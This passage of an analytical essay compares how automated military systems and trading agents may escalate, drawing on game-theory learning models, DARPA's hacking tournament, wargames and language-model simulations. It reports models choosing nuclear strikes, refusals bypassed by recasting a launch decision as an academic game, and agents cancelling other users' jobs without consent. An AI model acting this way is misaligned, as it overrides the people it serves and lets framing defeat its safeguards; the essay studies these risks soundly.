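Two-player zero-sum games are a special case because they become chaotic only in the limit of perfect memory, so any forgetting lets the players settle. With three or more players, even zero-sum games are chaotic over a range of memory lengths. One reason may be that the players in a larger group cannot all be completely opposed to one another. If payoffs always add up to zero, the correlation between any two players' payoffs is only −0.5 on average in a group of three, and −0.01 in a group of 101. A trader in a crowded zero-sum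 market therefore has, on average, little direct conflict with any other single trader.

Sanders and colleagues assumed that every player affects every other. Hussain, Leonte and colleagues (2023), in *Stability of Multi-Agent Learning*, considered players on a network who interact only with their neighbours. Each player has an exploration rate, which measures how willing they are to use moves that seem inferior and has the same effect as α/β. They proved that learning settles if every player's rate exceeds half the strength of the interaction between neighbours, multiplied by the largest number of neighbours that any player has. This threshold does not depend directly on the total number of players.

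If the interaction strength is 1, players in a ring are guaranteed to settle when their exploration rates are above 1, because each has two neighbours regardless of the ring's size. If 100 players all interact with one another, each has 99 neighbours and the guarantee requires a rate above 49.5. At such a rate the players would choose almost at random, which would be stable but useless to a trader or a general. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so some groups will settle with much less exploration.

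Interaction strength here means how far the game between two neighbours is from zero-sum. If every pair's game is exactly zero-sum, the strength is zero and any positive exploration rate is enough for play to settle, however many players there are. Play among three hostile powers with a separate zero-sum dispute between each pair would therefore settle, although it often does not in three-player zero-sum games of the kind Sanders and colleagues studied.

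Armed forces probably resemble models in which each player interacts with only a few others more than models in which everyone interacts with everyone, because each country has few serious military rivals. Traders on an exchange all affect one another because they react to the same prices, although each sees the others mostly through a single number, the price. But one country can also add many players to the game. A thousand drones count as one player in these models if they follow the same learned policy, but as a thousand if each adapts separately during a battle.

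### Evidence that opposition causes cycles

Other research finds that opposition makes it harder for players to settle. Pangallo, Heinrich and Farmer (2017), in *Best reply structure and equilibrium convergence in generic games*, began with a very simple learner that always chooses the best reply to the opponent's last move. Two such players either reach a pair of moves that neither wants to change or repeat a cycle of moves. With ten moves each and a payoff correlation of −0.7, only 2.7% of random games had no cycles. Positive correlations made cycles rarer.

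Real players are usually less impulsive, so Pangallo and colleagues also simulated six more realistic learning rules. The share of cycles in a game explained more than 75% of the variation in how often each rule failed to settle.

This seems to contradict the finding that enemies settle most easily. Much of the difference probably comes from how the players learn. Under one of the main learning rules tested, players lost 18% of their old scores at each step but responded strongly to what they remembered. Galla and Farmer found that enemies settled when they forgot quickly relative to how strongly they responded. Opposition seems to make players' strategies cycle, and the learning rule then determines whether the cycles shrink or grow.

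### Matching pennies

The simplest example of this circling is a game called matching pennies. Suppose an attacker sends a drone along one of two routes, and a defender can guard only one of them. If they choose the same route, the defender gains 1 and the attacker loses 1, and the reverse happens if they choose different routes. Neither can do better than to pick a route at random with equal odds, because the other side can exploit any habit.

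Suppose both sides learn by a method called multiplicative weights. Each gives both routes a weight, chooses between them in proportion to the weights, and multiplies each weight after every round by *e* raised to the power of 0.1 times the route's expected payoff. The 0.1 is the step size. Let *a* be how far the defender's chance of choosing the first route is above 50%, in percentage points, and *b* the same for the attacker. While both numbers are small, the rule changes them as follows:

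- new *a* = *a* + 0.1*b*
- new *b* = *b* − 0.1*a*

At each step, the defender moves towards the attacker's favourite route, and the attacker moves away from the defender's. Their squared distance from the 50–50 point is *a*² + *b*², where *a* and *b* are the defender's and attacker's deviations from 50–50. After one step it becomes (*a* + 0.1*b*)² + (*b* − 0.1*a*)², which simplifies to 1.01(*a*² + *b*²), so the squared distance grows by 1% a step. The two sides circle the 50–50 point about once every 63 steps, and each circle is about 37% wider than the last.

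The optimistic version of the rule counts the latest payoff twice and subtracts the one before it, so each side reacts to where its opponent seems to be heading. The first equation now uses 2*b* minus the previous *b* in place of *b*, and the second changes *a* in the same way. After the first few steps, the squared distance from 50–50 shrinks by about 1% a step. The two sides still circle, but each circle is about 27% narrower than the last, and they settle at 50–50.

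Play under the original rule can also settle if both sides forget a small share α of their old scores at each step. The squared distance is then multiplied by (1 − α)² + 0.01 at each step, so it shrinks if α is greater than about 0.5%. With a larger step size of 0.5, α would have to be more than 13%. This fits *A taxonomy of learning dynamics in 2 × 2 games* (Pangallo, Sanders and colleagues, 2017), which found that players in such games fail to settle because they adapt too quickly to each other's moves.

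### When the same rule becomes chaotic

Cheung and Piliouras (2019), in *Vortices Instead of Equilibria in MinMax Optimization*, proved that the multiplicative weights learning rule is chaotic in almost all zero-sum games. They took a small region containing all the scores the players might start with and calculated how its volume changed as the players learned. The volume grew exponentially, so even a very precise estimate of the starting scores eventually became useless for prediction. The result also held when the players used different step sizes or mixed several related learning rules, and in networks with many players. It is consistent with the work of Sanders and colleagues, who expected chaos when players have perfect memory, as they do under multiplicative weights.

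The players' average behaviour over a long period still approaches the equilibrium, but they can spend long stretches far from it. *Chaos, Extremism and Optimism* (Cheung and Piliouras, 2020) reports a simulation of two players learning rock-paper-scissors. Over 30,000 steps, both players became fixed on a single move 22 times, choosing it at least 99.5% of the time. Each episode lasted about 350 steps, so together they took up about a quarter of the period. The paper also proves that in most zero-sum games, some starting points arbitrarily close to the equilibrium lead to such extremes. If one of the moves were a large attack, a player could choose it almost constantly for hundreds of steps even if its long-run average were moderate.

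They then compared both rules in zero-sum games and in coordination games, in which the players always receive the same payoff.

| Learning rule | Zero-sum game | Coordination game |
|---|---|---|
| Multiplicative weights | Volume expands, chaos | Volume contracts |
| Optimistic version | Volume contracts | Volume expands, chaos |

So neither rule is safe in both kinds of game. A designer who expects a pure enemy would choose the optimistic rule, and one who expects a partner would choose the original. If the enemy also wants to avoid a wider war, the designer has to judge whether the conflict or that shared interest matters more, and could choose the wrong rule.

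Volume can contract even while players move away from where they started, as Cheung and Piliouras point out. Suppose both players in matching pennies want to match. The second equation becomes new *b* = *b* + 0.1*a*. The sum of *a* and *b* grows by 10% a step, while their difference shrinks by 10%. The volume (here an area) is multiplied by 1.1 × 0.9 = 0.99 each step, so it contracts even though the players are moving quickly away from 50–50. They are moving toward agreement, and a small initial lean determines which route they agree on.

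### Games with both opposed and common interests

Most conflicts lie between these two extremes. Cheung and Tao (2020), in *Chaos of Learning Beyond Zero-sum and Coordination via Game Decompositions*, split every two-player game into a zero-sum part, which is half the difference between the players' payoffs, and a coordination part, which is half their sum. Under multiplicative weights, the zero-sum part pushes the volume to expand and the coordination part pushes it to contract. If the zero-sum part always outweighs the coordination part, the game is chaotic almost everywhere, even when the players are not purely opposed.

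In the earlier example of two forces that could advance or hold back, each gained 1 by advancing alone, lost 1 if only the other advanced, and lost 10 if both advanced and fought. The zero-sum part of this game doesn't affect the volume, because in that part a force gains the same amount by advancing whatever the other does. Only the shared loss from fighting affects the volume, and it makes the volume contract. Typically, one force will end up advancing and the other holding back, since advancing is worthwhile only against an opponent who holds back.

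If fighting reduces each side's payoff by only 1, advancing is always at least as good as holding back. Both sides then learn to advance every time, so every encounter ends in a fight. Their behaviour is stable in the sense that a small change in either side's habits dies out, but the outcome is as violent as the game allows.

Common interests do not guarantee that learning settles, either. In *Unpredictable Dynamics in Congestion Games*, Bielawski, Chotibut and colleagues (2022) studied a large population choosing between two routes that become slower as more people use them. Everyone wants to avoid crowding, and game theorists usually regard such games as good examples of stability, but learning may not settle if everyone reacts to yesterday's crowding at once.

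Suppose the two routes are equally good, nobody forgets anything, and the first route's share of the traffic exceeds 50% by *x* percentage points. Near an even split, the next day's excess is (1 − *k*/4)*x*, where *k* is the population's combined intensity of choice. At *k* = 10 the factor is −1.5, so an excess of 2 points on the first route becomes an excess of 3 points on the second, then 4.5 on the first. The traffic settles only if *k* is below 8. Because *k* grows in proportion to the population, doubling the traffic can destabilize the system even if no one becomes more impatient.

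Forgetting lowers the *k* at which the traffic stops settling, from 8 to 6 if people lose half their old scores each day. But if the routes are not equally good, a high *k* can produce chaos among people who forget nothing, and enough forgetting turns that chaos into a regular swing between two values. Bielawski and colleagues therefore describe memory loss as making the system more predictable, though the traffic still doesn't settle. Traders who all move into whichever strategy paid best yesterday face a similar problem, although a crowded trade, unlike a crowded road, can keep rising in value for a while.

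### Few armies and many traders

These models give some reason to expect military systems to be more stable than trading programs, because armed forces usually face a few opponents, while a trading program reacts to thousands of others. Larger, denser groups settle into stable behavior less easily. The expected difference has little to do with caution. Two rivals who learn from each other and forget a little may settle fairly easily even if their interests are completely opposed, and the same would be true of two such trading firms.

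But enemies may not be as opposed as this argument requires. In the earlier patrol example, a 0.16% chance of an escalation that both sides dreaded was enough to raise the payoff correlation from −1 to 0. In Galla and Farmer's random games, that change goes from the most stable part of the range to one of the least stable. The comparison is loose, because the correlation in those games comes from thousands of unrelated payoffs, while the patrols' correlation comes from one shared disaster. If that disaster outweighs everything else, the patrols are playing something close to a coordination game, in which they will probably settle but may at first disagree about who should give way.

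Long memory may also make armed forces less stable in these models. They record and study an enemy's signals and tactics for use years later, which suggests that their memory is long. A force that deliberately forgot what it knew about its enemy would be more stable in the models, but few commanders would accept that. Similarly, Galla and Farmer expected financial markets to be chaotic because traders have a huge number of possible moves and take years to learn.

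Learning also needs repetition. In matching pennies with a step size of 0.1, the distance from the 50–50 point takes about 139 rounds to double. Trading programs can run that many rounds in well under a second. Two patrols that meet three times a week would take about 46 weeks, which would give commanders time to notice the change and intervene. Designers can speed up learning by training weapons in simulation, but then each side trains against a simulated enemy, and the two real systems may still have no experience with each other when they meet.

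Chaos in these models also differs from escalation. In chaotic play, the players' choices never settle and nobody can predict them for long, but the players may be switching between harmless moves. Unpredictability can even protect a player, because an enemy has to predict a player's habits to exploit them. Galla and Farmer argue that a patient observer could learn to predict a simple cycle, but that no realistic amount of data would be enough to predict the most complicated kinds of chaos. A flash war requires the reactions to grow in force, and loop gain is a more direct measure of that growth.

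Finally, real payoffs are not random. Pangallo and colleagues compare their method with the work of the ecologist Robert May, who showed in the 1970s that large ecosystems with randomly chosen interactions tend to be unstable. Many real ecosystems have lasted a very long time, so they must differ from the random ones in ways ecologists are still trying to explain. Markets might also differ from random games, since exchanges and regulators have spent decades changing their rules after each crash. Nobody has had the same opportunity to adjust the rules between rival automated weapons, so random games may describe them better than they describe markets, but nobody has measured the payoffs of either well enough to tell.

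## Experiments in which automated opponents faced each other

Contest organizers set the payoffs, so researchers don't have to estimate them as they do for real armies and markets. On 4 August 2016 DARPA held the first hacking tournament in which every player was a computer. Seven systems competed in Las Vegas for nearly $4 million in prizes, according to DARPA's *Cyber Grand Challenge*.

### The Cyber Grand Challenge

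Each system defended its own copies of a set of small network services, all of which contained hidden flaws. It could repair its copies and attack the other six systems' copies, and no person could step in. Price, Zhivich and colleagues (2018), in *House Rules*, explain the scoring rules that they helped design. In each of 96 rounds, a system's score for a service was the product of three numbers:

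- availability, from 0 to 1, for how well and how fast the service ran
- security, which was 2 if every attack on the service failed and 1 if any succeeded
- attack, from 1 to 2, depending on how many of the six opponents the system broke into

The maximum score was 4. A system that did nothing scored 2 for a service if nobody had broken into it and 1 if somebody had.

A repaired service scored zero for one round while rivals inspected the new version. A system that repairs a flaw before anyone attacks loses 2 points. If it waits and a rival breaks in, it loses 1 point in the round of the attack and 2 in the round of the repair. Repairing early is therefore better only if the chance of a break-in exceeds two-thirds. This is the earlier threshold for acting on a warning, *F*/(*F* + *M*), with *F* = 2 and *M* = 1. This calculation assumes that repairs work and that the system notices a break-in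 at once.

Competitors broke into only 20 of the 82 services, or 24%. Price and colleagues conclude that systems would have scored higher by waiting for a successful attack before making repairs. Some made repairs without waiting, and one replaced all but three of its services, apparently whether or not anyone had broken into them.

In *the only winning move*, fuzyll (2016) used the published scores to calculate that an entry that did nothing would have finished third, with 258,500 points. The winner, Mayhem, scored 270,042 and was itself idle for about the last 30 rounds because it took too long to receive data. *Quantifiable & Comparable Evaluations of Cyber Defensive Capabilities* (2019) reports that one of the competing teams ran a similar simulation and also put the idle entry third. The idle entry's true score may be lower, because some attacks that failed against repaired services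 might have worked against an entry that repaired nothing.

Holding back benefited a system only when it came to repairs. Attacks carried no penalty, and a system could launch up to ten per round against each service of each opponent. A few teams sent generic attacks whenever they had no working one, and one team's attacks guessed at secret data, once correctly. The useless attacks also gave the victim more traffic to search, which could hide a real attack.

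The payoffs explain this behaviour. For two systems and one service that neither has repaired, each system scores 2 if neither attacks. If only one attacks, it scores 4 and the other scores 1. If both attack, each scores 2. Attacking therefore doubles a system's score whatever the other does, and both systems score the same in an all-out exchange as in peace. The payoff correlation is −0.89, close to pure opposition. The contest therefore shows how automated enemies behave when no outcome is disastrous for both. It could not show a runaway exchange of attacks, because the limit of ten per round capped every response.

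Teams in the tournament did look for ways to cause damage that the rules had not anticipated. The organizers had prevented teams from flooding one another with traffic. One team instead wrote attacks that broke into a service, scored, and then sent the victim's computer into an endless loop, which slowed the victim's other services too. Price and colleagues did not measure how many points anyone lost because of this. Another team planted a fake flaw that was easy to find but impossible to reach on the tournament's hardware, and several opponents wasted attacks on it.

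At least two systems also badly slowed their own services with faulty repairs. One system removed repairs that were working perfectly, because another service on the same computer was using too much processing power and made the repaired services look slow. An opponent watching from outside could easily have mistaken the removal for a response to an attack.

DARPA's later AI Cyber Challenge used language models, but the systems did not attack one another. In the August 2025 final, seven teams' systems spent about 143 hours finding and repairing flaws in 53 software projects, according to *SoK* (2026).

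### RAND's wargame with automated forces

A wargame can include the shared danger that was missing from the hacking contest. *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (RAND, 2020) reports the results of one in which human players commanded forces that included autonomous systems and could choose how much autonomy to give those systems.

The speed of these systems led to unintended escalation. Yuna Huh Wong, the study's lead author, said in RAND's *The Serious Side of Gaming* (2020) that the machines escalated in ways the players did not expect and could not manage. Her team had wondered beforehand whether robots might destroy only each other and nobody would care. Instead, the fighting killed people, and Wong said the game was different after that.

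Players also changed their systems' level of autonomy to signal resolve. A player who gives a weapon more freedom to fire is deliberately raising its reaction factor in the loop, hoping the other side will back down. RAND thinks machines will probably be worse than people at interpreting such signals, especially signals of de-escalation. If so, the two sides' weapons could react to each other's shots and miss what the players meant to signal by changing the settings.

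This was a single exploratory game, and people had to judge what the machines would do. There was no matching game with crewed forces, so it cannot show how much of the escalation came from automation and how much from the crisis. RAND recommends more games with other scenarios.

CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* describes a randomized set of crisis games in early 2023 in which the organizers varied what players knew about how far a rival power had adopted AI. The differences had no observable effect on the players' strategies, which counts a little against the idea that people facing an automated enemy will become more careful. But the players chose among diplomatic, economic and military options, and nobody asked them to design a weapon or set its limits.

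### Language models in simulated crises

Language models can play both sides of a crisis without a person judging each move. In a 2024 experiment by Rivera and colleagues, five models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, acted as leaders of nations in scenarios involving invasions and cyberattacks. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) reports that all five showed statistically significant escalation early on, some of it sudden and hard to predict. Peaceful actions were more common than escalation, but most of the models occasionally chose violent or nuclear actions.

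*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) describes a larger simulation in which GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two nuclear powers. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. On each turn, both sides announced an intention and then secretly chose one of 30 actions, from surrender to all-out nuclear war. Nuclear-level actions carried a 5% to 15% risk of an accident that made the action more extreme, and only the side that had the accident knew that it was accidental.

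At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of the games, and at least one side threatened strategic nuclear strikes, the kind aimed at a whole country, in 76%. All-out strikes were much rarer. Gemini chose one, and accidents turned two lesser choices by GPT-5.2 into all-out strikes. After a nuclear-level action, the opponent de-escalated 25% of the time. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession or surrender.

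Twelve of the games had deadlines, which changed GPT-5.2's behavior the most. Without a deadline, it used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of its games and lost every game against another model. With a deadline, it used them in every game and won 75%. A side that is losing on the last turn has little reason to hold back, because waiting means accepting defeat. But the deadlines were part of the scenarios, so the stakes differed too, and Payne acknowledges that the effect of time pressure therefore can't be isolated. Claude's highest level of escalation was typically the same with and without a deadline.

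Two copies of GPT-5.2 showed the clearest restraint. In a 40-turn game about an alliance dispute, neither went beyond nuclear signalling, such as alerts and demonstrations, although one side was slowly losing territory. In the same scenario, the game between GPT-5.2 and Claude escalated to the use of nuclear weapons, and the game between Claude and Gemini reached threats of strategic strikes. The choice of systems therefore made a large difference, though one game per pairing is very little evidence.

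These results also seem to show that one cautious side is not enough to prevent escalation. However, the rules penalised caution, because the side that chose the more aggressive action took territory from the other. The amount grew with the gap between the two actions, and a large enough lead won the game. Fighting weakened both sides' forces, and two all-out strikes on the same turn would have ended the game in mutual destruction, but every game produced a winner. Real governments would also consider the deaths, so the experiment is better evidence about software that pursues victory than about governments that fear a nuclear war.

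GPT-5.2's losses are consistent with an earlier result from Payne and a colleague. In their repeated prisoner's dilemma tournaments, which included nearly 32,000 decisions by language models, OpenAI's models stayed highly cooperative even when opponents exploited them. Opponents in the nuclear games likewise learned that GPT-5.2 usually held back, but they misjudged it for that reason when a deadline approached. On the last turn of one game, Gemini predicted a conventional attack, citing GPT-5.2's habit of not carrying out its threats, but GPT-5.2 launched a nuclear attack.

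Wording can also remove a model's restraint. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) tests nine models in a contest over a fictional resource in which only their side has nuclear weapons and the opponent cannot retaliate. Several models, Claude Sonnet in particular, refused to answer when asked directly whether to launch, but all nine took part when the same decision was presented as a move in an academic game. Refusal is a conservative default, and here it depended on how the question was phrased. An enemy who could influence the text a military model reads would have good reason to look for phrasing that prevents refusal.

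All these models were trained on human writing, including a great deal about the Cold War, so some of their moves may imitate that writing. Newer models have since replaced Payne's three. A language model that takes a minute to write out its reasoning is also a poor stand-in for a missile battery that follows fixed rules.

### Markets full of automated traders

Unlike Payne's games, simulated markets usually have plenty of runs but no adversaries. Wang and Saxena (2026), in *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?*, first tested how three inexpensive language models trade. Each model managed 300 shares and received recent prices, sometimes with an unsourced headline that the company was under investigation. With the headline, GPT-5.6 Luna sold in 77% of cases, while DeepSeek V4 Flash and Gemini 3.5 Flash always sold. They nearly always sold everything. Without a headline, Luna never traded, but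 DeepSeek often sold after large price falls if it was already losing money.

Wang and Saxena then put hundreds of agents that followed these habits into a simulated market for an hour. Each agent made a decision every four minutes. Other traders bought whenever the price fell below $100, the share's true value, but they could absorb only a limited amount of selling at a time. The fake headline by itself moved the price by 0.1%. With DeepSeek agents in the market, it made the price fall by at least 5% in 2% of runs with 100 agents, 92% with 200, and 100% with 300.

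The table shows the average deepest fall with DeepSeek agents. The sell program was a large seller that traded for ten minutes, and the outside crash resembled the one in May 2010.

| Agents and controls | Fake headline | Sell program | Outside crash |
|---|---|---|---|
| No agents | 0.1% | 2.6% | 9.2% |
| 400 agents, no controls | 9.6% | 6.7% | 17.3% |
| Orders freeze for ten minutes after a sharp fall | 1.1% | 2.6% | 9.2% |
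| An agent stops trading after losing 3% | 3.6% | 3.3% | 9.2% |
| Agents ignore headlines without a second source | 0.1% | 6.7% | 17.3% |
| The pause that American exchanges use | 8.2% | 6.7% | 12.9% |

In the outside crash, the agents nearly doubled the fall but did not make it run away. If each drop in price led to further drops in a constant ratio, the loop gain would be about 0.47, since 9.2/(1 − 0.47) is about 17.3. Luna's agents did not amplify the crash, because they did not sell in response to prices.

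The loss limit provides the best experimental evidence here for conservative defaults. When agents stopped trading after losing 3%, the outside crash was no deeper than it would have been without any agents. When Wang and Saxena kept the 3% trigger but had agents sell their shares, as an ordinary stop-loss order does, the price fell by more than half in 400 of 450 runs. Each wave of sales pushed more agents past their limits.

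Speed mattered more in this market than a simple loop-gain calculation implies. When the DeepSeek agents decided every minute instead of every four, the outside crash deepened from 17.3% to 35.9%. The traders who bought cheap shares needed time to absorb each wave of selling, and faster agents gave them less. Calming forces between armies may also need time. An officer's one-minute check of a radar contact, for example, can damp an exchange only if each round takes longer than a minute.

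The American limit up-limit down pause never started after the fake headline because the agents' orders arrived over four minutes, so the five-minute average that sets the price band fell along with the price. Freezing orders worked better, but it also halted 400 DeepSeek agents about 0.6 times in an ordinary hour. A trading firm can tolerate that, but a ship's crew could not tolerate its defences freezing for ten minutes every other hour.

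Even when the market mixed agents running on all three models, the headline caused a crash in 92% of runs with 200 agents. Spreading out the agents' decisions helped more. When each agent had its own decision cycle of between one and ten minutes, the market crashed in 13% of runs with 400 agents, but in 97% with 600. The simulation covers a single stock with a known true value, which makes recovery easier than it may be in a real panic.

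An enemy could exploit this market without hacking a single agent, by selling borrowed shares, posting the false headline and profiting from the fall. This is a market version of behavioural hacking. Luna held its shares in 318 of 324 decisions about two false reports from real past hoaxes, usually replying that the news needed confirmation, but it sold everything after a fake press release.

Instability also arises without any outside shock. In *Machine Spirits* (2026), some language models pushed the price of a simulated asset to as much as 14.9 times its fundamental value, while earlier studies had found no speculative bubbles without a shock. Bubbles could form even when only a minority of the models were prone to them. When Gemini 3 Flash traded among five copies of Qwen3-14B, a smaller model, it used a strategy that made more money by exploiting the other traders and left the market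 more volatile.

A simulated market's crash rate depends heavily on what its builders assume about traders. *Behavioral Prior Elicitation via LLM for Heterogeneous-Agent Bitcoin Flash-Crash Simulation* (2026) reports crashes in 17.6% of runs when a language model supplied the traders' likely behaviour, 15.2% when the assumptions came from earlier research, and 0.8% when they were deliberately broad. Simulated crash rates are therefore little help in judging whether markets are more stable than military systems. The effect of changing one rule within the same simulation is more informative.

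### Separate agents that are not enemies

The two claims about enemies depend on the assumption that hostility changes how systems interact. Some of the trouble may come simply from having a separate system for each party. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compared a single agent that served every user with teams in which each user had their own agent, across 77 scenarios and five language models. The users wanted different things from a shared resource but did not want to harm each other.

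In one set of scenarios, 4 to 16 researchers shared a budget for running AI jobs overnight that was too small to cover everything. With Claude Opus 5, a single agent achieved 64% of the best possible result. Separate agents achieved 30% when they could message each other and 7% when they could not. Claude Sonnet 5 did worse in every arrangement, but the arrangements ranked in the same order.

Much of this failure came from agents doing nothing. As teams grew from four agents to sixteen, the share of Sonnet 5 agents that ever acted fell from 66% to 10%. Agents based on GPT and Qwen models, by contrast, cancelled or shrank other users' jobs without consent between 3.9 and 7.1 times per run, while Opus 5 agents never did. Runs with such interference usually had better overall results than runs of the same scenario without it, so taking from others could help the group while harming individual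 users.

Messages were not always useful either. In scenarios where Opus 5 agents booked urgent patients into a full clinic, they succeeded 69.5% of the time with direct messages and 81% without them, when they could still read shared patient notes. This is a slight reason not to assume that a channel between two militaries' systems would calm them, although notes that everyone can see may work better than private messages.

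Adding a leader to direct the other agents improved results in the budget scenarios at every team size, but enemies cannot appoint a common leader. Opus 5 agents that had to share computers to test and merge software repairs before a deadline did about as well without a leader as with one, once they all knew the same order of priority. Paliskara and colleagues' clinic agents also overtook the single agent once they all had clear instructions for booking patients. Rival armed forces could agree on similar rules, as navies have for encounters at sea, but they might have reason to cheat, which the agents in these experiments did not.

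The comparison changes two things at once, because the agents in a team work separately and also serve different people. Testing a team of separate agents that all serve one person would show how much of the loss comes from each change. The harm was mostly unfinished work and missed appointments, and nothing in these scenarios resembled two sides escalating against each other.

### What a direct test would need

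None of the experiments above changes how opposed the two sides are while keeping the systems the same. Payne's games about the alliance change the systems but keep the conflict the same. *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (2026) comes closer by examining how language models respond to structural features of conflict between states, but a test of the two claims would also need a comparable experiment on markets.

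The caution claim is about designers, so the test has to begin with them. Some teams would build automated systems to face an enemy who will exploit every weakness, and others would build them to face a commercial rival. Both groups would have the same budget, tools and possible actions. The researchers would then run all the systems in one simulated environment, sometimes with strongly opposed payoffs and sometimes with a serious loss that both sides would share.

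To measure the loop gain, the researchers would add a small disturbance, such as a false radar contact or a mistaken order, and record how strongly each side reacted in every round. They would have to repeat this with larger disturbances to identify systems that are stable only against small ones.

Suppose the average loop gains came out as follows. The numbers are invented.

| | Strongly opposed payoffs | Partly shared payoffs |
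|---|---|---|
| **Systems built to face an enemy** | 0.90 | 0.70 |
| **Systems built to face a commercial rival** | 1.20 | 0.95 |

Both claims would then be right, because building for an enemy lowers the gain under either set of payoffs, and sharing a loss lowers it regardless of who built the systems. But anyone comparing only a military system at 0.90 with a market at 0.95 would conclude that hostility makes hardly any difference. Comparisons between real armies and real markets have this weakness because both the designers and the payoffs differ.

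Two further variations would test the strongest forms of the claims. In one, each side could search in advance for the input that provokes the most damaging response. In the other, a referee could halt both sides at once. Without the second variation, researchers could easily conclude that traders' common interest produces stability that actually comes from the exchange's power to stop trading.

If language models play either side, the researchers should also vary the wording separately from the payoffs. The word "enemy" may make a model more aggressive because of stories in its training data, even if nothing else changes. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026) uses a related method, adding sentences about existential threats and nuclear options to otherwise comparable crisis scenarios.

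If exchanges escalated out of control in 5% of runs under one condition and 10% under another, the test would need about 430 runs of each to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, or about 1,700 for the four combinations in the table. Wang and Saxena's market simulation shows that this many runs is practical when simple programs stand in for language models.

The designers would be harder to simulate than the machines. A volunteer who plays a designer facing an imagined enemy does not expect an inquiry if the weapon shoots down an ally, or the loss of a ship if it fires too late. Rival armed forces could make the experiment more realistic by letting a neutral laboratory run their actual software against each other, but they would have to hand over their wartime reserve modes, the settings held back for war, which they have the most reason to hide.
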